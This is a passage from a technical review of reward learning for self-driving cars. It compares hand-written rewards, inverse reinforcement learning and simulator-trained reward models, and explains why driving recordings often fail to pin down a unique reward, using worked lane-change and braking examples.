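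An engineer could add a penalty for making others brake, but would then have to decide how many seconds of delay the car should accept to avoid doing so. IRL can estimate this trade-off from drivers' behaviour, as it did for the 100 drivers behind the lorry. Somebody must still include cut-ins among the features or use a network flexible enough to learn them.

Local custom is a different problem, because several customs may work equally well. When two cars meet on a road wide enough for only one, traffic flows smoothly whether the custom is to let the uphill or the downhill car pass first, as long as every driver follows it. Cars trained by self-play could settle on either custom and earn the same reward, so they may learn the wrong one for the town where they are used. *DriveZero* cites a 2026 method called SPICED that adds a small amount of human driving to self-play to bring it closer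 to human conventions. That is evidence for using human data, though using it this way doesn't require learning a reward.

The best evidence for a learned reward is still Motional's road test, in which adding the learned scorer to a search more than doubled the distance driven between safety takeovers. The scorer supplemented the search's hand-written reward rather than replacing it.

### Reward models that learn from a simulator

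Some recent systems described as learning a reward do not infer it from human behaviour. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that turns camera images and a navigation command into a trajectory, first by imitating human drivers and then with PPO. The reward for PPO comes from a neural network, the "reward world model", that takes the images and a proposed trajectory and predicts eight of the scores NAVSIM would give that trajectory, including collisions, progress and lane keeping.

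Jiang and colleagues train a network to predict the scores that the NAVSIM simulator gives to trajectories, some of which come from human recordings. They call this inverse reinforcement learning, but it isn't IRL in the strict sense, because engineers had already written the reward and the network only learned a faster way to estimate it. The estimate is useful because the policy can then train without running the simulator, but the network cannot learn a preference that NAVSIM leaves out.

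PPO raised the policy's score on the real camera views of NAVSIM's second version only slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9. The component for progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while the one for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.3 to 96.9. The result also depended on how strongly training kept the policy close to the human demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues tried three settings, and two of them left the policy with a lower score than it had before PPO.

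Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained a more general reward model with about a billion parameters. It reads a front camera image and a proposed trajectory, explains in words what is good or bad about the trajectory, and then scores it. The training trajectories came from human drivers, from a library of other recorded motions and from planners, so they included many bad ones. Their labels had three sources:

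- NAVSIM's rules scored collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort.
- A separate rule checked whether the trajectory ended close enough, measured sideways, to where the human driver went.
- Qwen3.5, a general-purpose AI model, judged whether the car would run a red light or cross a solid line.

This isn't strictly IRL either. Human driving is the reference only for the second label, which records where the driver went but little about how they drove. On 5,000 test trajectories, the model judged collisions correctly 81% of the time and solid lines and red lights 98% of the time, although the "correct" answers for solid lines and red lights also came from Qwen3.5.

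Chen and colleagues then used the model to train a driving policy on Bench2Drive. They started each run from the same imitation-trained policy and changed only the reward:

| Reward used for further training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned model's estimate of the NAVSIM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| NAVSIM score computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
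| Rules, plus the model's scores for route and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward improved the driving score 76% as much as the rules did, even though the model had trained only on real camera images and Bench2Drive's are artificial. It could therefore help where exact object positions, which the rules need, are unavailable. Where the rules can be computed, they are the better reward, and the model is more useful for judging what they omit. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the last gain, of 2.1 points, could be partly due to chance.

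Choosing between finished trajectories was harder. When a planner proposed four, the model's choices raised the average NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 90.5. Always choosing the best of the four would have raised it to 93.0.

### Which comparisons are fair?

| System | Source of the reward | Data | Training compute | Benchmark and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL in CARLA | Hand-written | 300 million simulated steps | 8 GPUs for a week | longest6 v2: 64 |
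| CaRL in nuPlan | Hand-written, with a bonus for survival | 500 million steps from 269,075 scenes | 8 GPUs | nuPlan Val14: 91.3 replayed, 90.6 reactive |
| Gigaflow | Hand-written, with random weights | 1 trillion self-play samples | Similar to CaRL's billion-step version | nuPlan Val14: 93.8 reactive |
| DriveRL | Hand-written | 52 billion steps from 922,703 scenes | 96 GPUs for 21 hours | nuPlan Val14: 95.2 replayed, 94.3 reactive |
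| TreeIRL | Hand-written for the search, learned from human driving for the final choice | 1,360 hours of driving for the learned part | – | Motional's nuPlan scenes: 0.98 for comfort |
| IRL-VLA | Learned from NAVSIM scores | 1,192 NAVSIM training scenes | 8 GPUs | NAVSIM version 2, real views: 74.4 to 74.9 |
| DriveReward | Learned from simulator scores, a rule and AI labels | 200,000 or 300,000 trajectories (the paper gives both) | 32 GPUs for the reward model | Bench2Drive: 40.2 to 51.4 |

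Few of these rows can be compared with each other. Even DriveRL and CaRL, which share a benchmark, differ in their networks, simulated traffic and amount of training as well as their rewards. TreeIRL and the copy of Gigaflow drove the same scenes, but only TreeIRL searches ahead before every decision.

The fairest comparisons are within a single study, but each answers a narrower question. Jaeger and colleagues compared two hand-written rewards. Chen and colleagues compared a set of rules with a network trained to predict those rules. Motional compared its search with and without its scorer, a reward learned from people, but used that reward only to choose among finished trajectories, not to train a policy.

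None of these studies trains the same policy, in the same simulator and with the same compute, on a hand-written reward and on one inferred from human driving. Such an experiment could use four rewards:

1. route completion with penalties, as in CaRL
2. a weighted sum of named features, with weights learned by maximum-entropy IRL from human recordings
3. the same features, with weights that engineers tune by hand
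4. the first reward plus the second

Comparing the second and third would separate the value of learning the weights from the value of choosing good features. The total should include the compute used for IRL and the engineers' tuning runs.

Each reward would also need its own search for a good mini-batch size. Roach's complex reward scored 13 points higher than route completion at a mini-batch size of 256 but 36 points lower at 1,024, so a study that fixed either size would have reached a misleading conclusion. Each reward would also need several training runs, because scores from identical set-ups had standard deviations of up to 11 points.

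The choice of test matters just as much. A nuPlan score would favour a hand-written reward built from nuPlan's terms, and a score based on distance from the human driver's path would favour IRL. A fairer test would include outcomes that neither reward was fitted to, such as how often the car makes other drivers brake hard, how passengers rate the ride, and how well the car drives in a town with different driving customs.

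## Can demonstrations show what drivers value?

Even a fair comparison of learned and hand-written rewards would only show which produces better driving, not what the recorded drivers wanted. Whether recordings can show what drivers wanted depends on identifiability, which means that the data could single out one reward function or one class of equivalent rewards. Recordings of one driver under one set of road conditions generally cannot do this, even if they are unlimited.

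### Why many rewards fit the same driving

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's condition whatever the driver does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the same is true of any constant reward. Maximum-entropy IRL rules such rewards out because a driver with nothing to gain would choose at random, which real drivers don't do.

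Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but in a maximum-entropy model it makes the driver choose the better option more consistently. Demonstrations therefore determine the scale of the rewards only if the engineer already knows how consistent drivers are.

The most important ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ to

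$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This pays the driver early for reaching a promising state and takes the payment back later. To see that it leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the new rewards along any drive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r'_t=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t-\Phi(s_0).$$

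Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. The leftover term at the far end shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The values of all actions in a state also shift equally, so a maximum-entropy driver keeps the same action probabilities. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

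Cao and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. With 1,000 states and five actions, a reward on states and actions consists of 5,000 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so complete knowledge of the driver's policy supplies only 4,000 independent numbers. That leaves 1,000 free, one per state. All the rewards that fit a policy π have the form

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

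where v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero gives r = log π, the same reward for copying the driver that the basic form of adversarial IRL learns. Rawat and Rust use it as a warning, because it fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

### A lane change on a wet road

The formula for r includes P, the probabilities of what happens after each action. A reward defined on states and actions can therefore reflect the road conditions during the recordings.

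Suppose a driver behind a slow lorry can either move quickly into a small gap in the left lane or wait for a larger one. Waiting loses 1 point for the delay. The quick lane change has no immediate penalty, but on a dry road it leaves the car too close to another vehicle 5% of the time, which loses 10 points one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the quick lane change has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.05 × (−10) = −0.45, compared with −1 for waiting. A maximum-entropy driver makes the quick lane change 63% of the time.

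IRL could instead learn a reward of −0.45 for choosing the quick lane change, −1 for waiting and 0 for being too close. This is the true reward after shaping, with a potential of −10 for the "too close" state and 0 elsewhere. It fits the dry-road recordings exactly. On a wet road, however, the car slides, and the quick lane change leaves it too close half the time:

| Manoeuvre | True value, dry | Learned value, dry | True value, wet | Learned value, wet |
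|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick lane change | −0.45 | −0.45 | −4.50 | −0.45 |
| Wait for a larger gap | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On the wet road, a driver with the true reward would make the quick lane change only 3% of the time, but a car with the learned reward would still prefer it, because that reward includes the danger only as a fixed penalty for the manoeuvre, regardless of road conditions.

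Shaping does not cause this error. If the learned reward also depended on the next state, it could subtract 9 points only when the quick lane change ended too close. Its expected value on the wet road would then be 0.5 × (−9) = −4.5, which is correct. But on the dry road, subtracting 9 points in 5% of cases leads to the same choices as subtracting 0.45 every time, so nobody could tell from the recordings which penalty the driver had in mind.

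### When different conditions reveal the reward

Recordings from both roads would settle this example. Let u be the immediate advantage of the quick lane change over waiting, and t the value of being too close instead of safely in lane. In a maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values. The odds are 63 to 37 on the dry road and 3 to 97 on the wet one, which gives (before rounding)

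$$u+0.9\times0.05\,t=0.55,\qquad u+0.9\times0.5\,t=-3.5.$$

The solution is t = −10 and u = 1, the true values.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two drivers share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in the dynamics they face, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "enough" into a test that a computer can run. Let P<sub>a</sub><sup>1</sup> and P<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup> be the transition tables for action a in the two situations, and let n be the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

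$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations the two situations provide. There are 2n unknowns, one value per state for each driver. A rank of 2n − 1 leaves only a constant undetermined, and that constant cannot be determined from any behaviour.

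The theorem requires the engineer to know both sets of dynamics, both discount factors, how noisily the drivers choose, and the probability of every action in every state. Cao and colleagues also warn that two situations can differ enough for the theorem to hold but too little for it to be useful in practice. If the second road left the car too close 6% of the time instead of 50%, 1,000 recorded choices on each road would give t a standard error of about 10, as large as t itself. With the wet road's 50%, the standard error is about 0.5.

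Differences in patience are harder to use, because nobody records a driver's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two experts in which, for every pair of discount factors, there was a reward that reproduced both experts' policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many drivers are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. This is mostly harmless for driving. A driver may prefer sunshine but cannot change the weather, so a reward for sunshine alone would not affect the car's choices.

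Engineers could choose which driving conditions to record. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning algorithm pick the dynamics for each new demonstration. The algorithm estimates how much the best policy under each option would change with the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, then requests the most informative option. The researchers suggest varying the road conditions in a driving simulator, where that costs little compared with an expert's time.

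They tested the method on small random problems with 20 states and ten available sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss of true reward across 1,000 unfamiliar dynamics:

| Demonstrations | Method | Worst loss, in hundredths of a point |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses the dynamics | IRL | 12.6 |
| All ten dynamics in rotation | IRL | 19.6 |
| One set of dynamics | IRL | 24.4 |
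| One set of dynamics | Behaviour cloning | 20.0 |

With only one set of dynamics, copying the expert's actions transferred better than learning a reward. These results support the usual argument for IRL, that a learned reward transfers better than copied actions, only when the demonstrations are varied enough to reveal the reward. In a second test on 100 random mazes, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. It often requested demonstrations in mazes with no reachable goal, because an expert who wanders at random there reveals that the ordinary cells all have the same reward. All of these problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the reward was linear in known features.

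### Averaging the rewards that fit

Often the recordings already exist and cover only one set of conditions. For this case, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the average, or centroid, of all the rewards compatible with the recordings. The set of compatible rewards is infinitely large, so they first limit it. Earlier work limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which makes some policies more likely than others before any data are considered. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values that a reward leads to, and choose the limits so that every policy counts equally.

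The centroid then has a simple formula. For an expert who always takes the best action, it is 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for the alternatives in the states the expert visited. For a maximum-entropy expert it is, up to rescaling,

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning. In the lane-change example, it assigns −0.46 to the quick lane change and −1.01 to waiting, so the car would again wrongly choose the quick lane change on the wet road.

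Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid on 10 by 10 grids where the controls worked in reverse in the new environment, so that "left" moved right. The resulting policies mostly replayed the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to do exactly that. The simulations illustrate this behaviour but do not measure whether it served the expert's aims. Computing the centroid takes little compute and no planning, and if the model of the expert is right, the centroid gives an optimal policy under the true reward in the original environment. But because it averages rewards that all fit driving on a dry road, it contains no information about driving on a wet one.

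### Keeping a distribution over rewards

*SocialTraj* uses Bayesian IRL to infer a driver's social angle, but the same method can infer a whole reward function. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, then raises the probability of those that make the demonstrations likely. Implementations usually draw thousands of sample rewards, which is too slow for large problems.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses variational inference, which approximates the desired distribution with a simpler one. Like IQ-Learn, the method avoids the inner loop by working with the value Q of each action. A neural network returns a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with a description of the state and action. Q-values with similar descriptions rise and fall together. Bellman's equation then turns the distribution over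 Q into one over rewards.

On 100 random 8 by 8 grids, each with five short demonstrations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a slow sampling method and 52.1% for an earlier variational one. Policies planned for the average reward achieved 71% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, compared with 75% for the sampling method.

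Bajgar and colleagues also planned for the worst 10% of plausible rewards, as a cautious car might. This lowered the true score from 71% to 67% and raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7. On the highway-env simulator, their method reached expert-level driving with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs, but all the methods reached that level with three demonstrations. They could check the intervals against true rewards only on the grids, where the simulated experts also followed the model of behaviour that the method assumes.

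For the wet road, such a method could in principle show that the penalty for being too close is uncertain, and a planner could respond by waiting. This is safer than relying on one arbitrary reward, but the car's caution depends partly on the prior.

### Drivers who speed and misjudge

All these methods assume some model of how a driver's wishes turn into actions. Suppose recorded drivers average 56 km/h where the limit is 50. They may value the time saved, or they may want to obey the limit and fail to watch the speedometer. IRL will normally infer that they prefer 56, because its model allows for random errors but not for errors that mostly go one way.

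Drivers' wrong beliefs can distort the inferred reward further. Rawat and Rust point out that much of this work assumes *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Suppose drivers on the wet road think a quick lane change leaves them too close 20% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. They will make it more often than they should. An engineer who solves the earlier equations with the true figure gets a penalty of 3.3 points for being too close, although the drivers' real penalty is 10. The car would then take risks that the drivers would have refused if they had understood them.

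The standard model assumes that people discount future rewards by the same factor at every step, but a driver may care a great deal about a ten-second wait now and hardly at all about the same wait later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that for such a driver, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy for a planner with standard discounting. This ambiguity can mislead a car even on the road where the demonstrations were recorded, whereas shaping does harm only when the dynamics change.

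One reply is that small mistakes in the model do limited damage. Villin and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong level of noise adds a loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour, which favours recording careful drivers. For systematic errors, a better reply is to add another kind of evidence. Aurora already asks people which of two motions they prefer, and someone who habitually speeds may still pick the slower one. These answers are also biased, but probably not in the same ways.

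### Crashes that never happen

Good drivers almost never crash, so their recordings put a lower limit on the penalty for a crash but hardly any upper limit. Suppose a risky overtake saves time worth 1 point and has a 1% chance of a crash, and none of 10,000 recorded drivers attempts it. A maximum-entropy model gives this outcome a probability of 99.99% if the crash penalty is 2,000 points, and even closer to 100% if it is a million. But the two penalties lead to very different driving. If pulling out of a side road saves time worth 1 point and has a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash, the expected penalty is 0.02 points under the lower penalty and 10 under the higher one, so a car using the lower penalty pulls out, while a car using the higher one waits indefinitely.

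In principle, the small risks that drivers accept put an upper limit on the penalty they assign to a crash. If they regularly pull out of that side road, the penalty is probably less than 100,000 points. But calculating the limit requires knowing the risk, and an engineer who overestimates the risk tenfold will set the limit ten times too low.

Constraint inference identifies actions that drivers treat as forbidden, so it doesn't need to estimate how heavily they penalise those actions. The evidence for a constraint is an attractive option that nobody takes. In the first lorry example, three manoeuvres had total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and waiting had a probability of 0.24. If a fourth option, passing on the verge, is added with a reward of 3, the probability of waiting falls to 0.09 because the model assigns most of the probability to the verge. Banning the verge restores the 0.24 and raises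 the log-likelihood of each recorded drive by 1.03. If the verge had a reward of −3, the ban would add only 0.004, because the model would already give the verge a very low probability.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this test to the constraints that its groups of drivers share. After learning each group's reward weights, the method finds the unvisited state whose ban would most improve the overall fit and bans it. It repeats this step until the improvement falls below a threshold.

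On a 5 by 5 grid, the method's mean squared error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. The separate groups probably don't explain the improvement, because in a comparison over 50 runs the error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, and it varied by about 0.03 between runs. The method also banned some harmless cells that the experts had no reason to visit. A car might similarly learn never to use a lane that was empty in the recordings by chance.

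The method handles only absolute bans, so it cannot learn a speed limit that drivers usually respect but sometimes break. A ban on crashing also doesn't help a car choose between options that all carry some risk. The method works more like the safety filters in Motional's cars.

### Braking and the brake lamp

Suppose the reward has one feature for hard braking and another for the car's own brake lamp being lit. If the lamp is on exactly when the car brakes hard, then

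$$w_{\text{brake}}\,x_{\text{brake}}+w_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}=(w_{\text{brake}}+w_{\text{lamp}})\,x_{\text{brake}},$$

and the recordings reveal only the sum of the weights. If the sum is −2, weights of −2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and −2, or even 3 and −5. A penalty on squared weights would choose −1 and −1, which looks reasonable but has no basis in the driver's behaviour. In a car with a broken lamp, these three pairs and the compromise would value hard braking at −2, 0, 3 and −1.

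For this reason, Rolland and colleagues' theorem for rewards built from features requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Real features are seldom exact copies, but near-copies cause a similar problem, because the division of credit between them then depends on a few unusual moments in the demonstrations.

The best way to separate correlated features is to record or simulate situations in which one occurs without the other, such as gentle braking that lights the brake lamp without a hard stop. Engineers can also leave the lamp out of the reward function, since they know that drivers brake to slow down, not to switch on a light. It is harder to know which feature to leave out for pairs such as speed and traffic density, because a driver may care about both.

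### What a context hierarchy adds and excludes

A context hierarchy reduces ambiguity by limiting the set of candidate rewards. Rolland and colleagues show that having fewer features also makes the reward easier to identify. But how contexts share parameters matters more than how many contexts there are.

In the lane-change example, engineers could treat "dry" and "wet" as two contexts. If the contexts share one penalty for being too close, that penalty has to fit both sets of recordings, and the two equations give the right answer. If each context has its own parameters, IRL can learn a fixed penalty of 0.45 for the quick lane change on dry roads and 4.5 on wet ones. These penalties fit both sets of recordings perfectly but give no basis for driving on snow. Engineers should therefore use separate parameters where people's preferences change, such as which side of the road to drive on, and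 shared parameters where only the car's response changes.

Context affects the other problems too:

- **Driver errors.** If people drive more erratically in rain and the model assumes the same consistency everywhere, IRL will conclude that they care less about everything when it rains. Letting consistency vary with context would fix this, but only if the reward itself stays the same in both.
- **Rare events.** Sharing a crash cost between contexts pools the few informative near misses. For bans, pooling can do harm. British and French recordings together cover both lanes, so constraint inference would forbid neither. Separate contexts would reveal the wrong lane in each country, but with fewer recordings per context, the method would also ban more harmless places.
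- **Correlated features.** One context in which braking and the lamp come apart is enough to separate their weights everywhere, provided all contexts share those weights.

Each of these benefits depends on the hierarchy being right. Suppose engineers use the same penalty for small gaps on motorways and in car parks, even though drivers in car parks happily pass within half a metre of other vehicles. The correct reward has two different penalties, so the learner can no longer find it, and more recordings will only make the learner more certain of a compromise. A flexible network might hide the mistake by adjusting other parts of the reward until the fit looked good. Rawat and Rust describe the same danger in economics, where researchers often fix the reward of one action in advance to make the rest identifiable. If they choose the wrong value, the model can still match the observed behaviour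 perfectly but mispredict what people do when conditions change.
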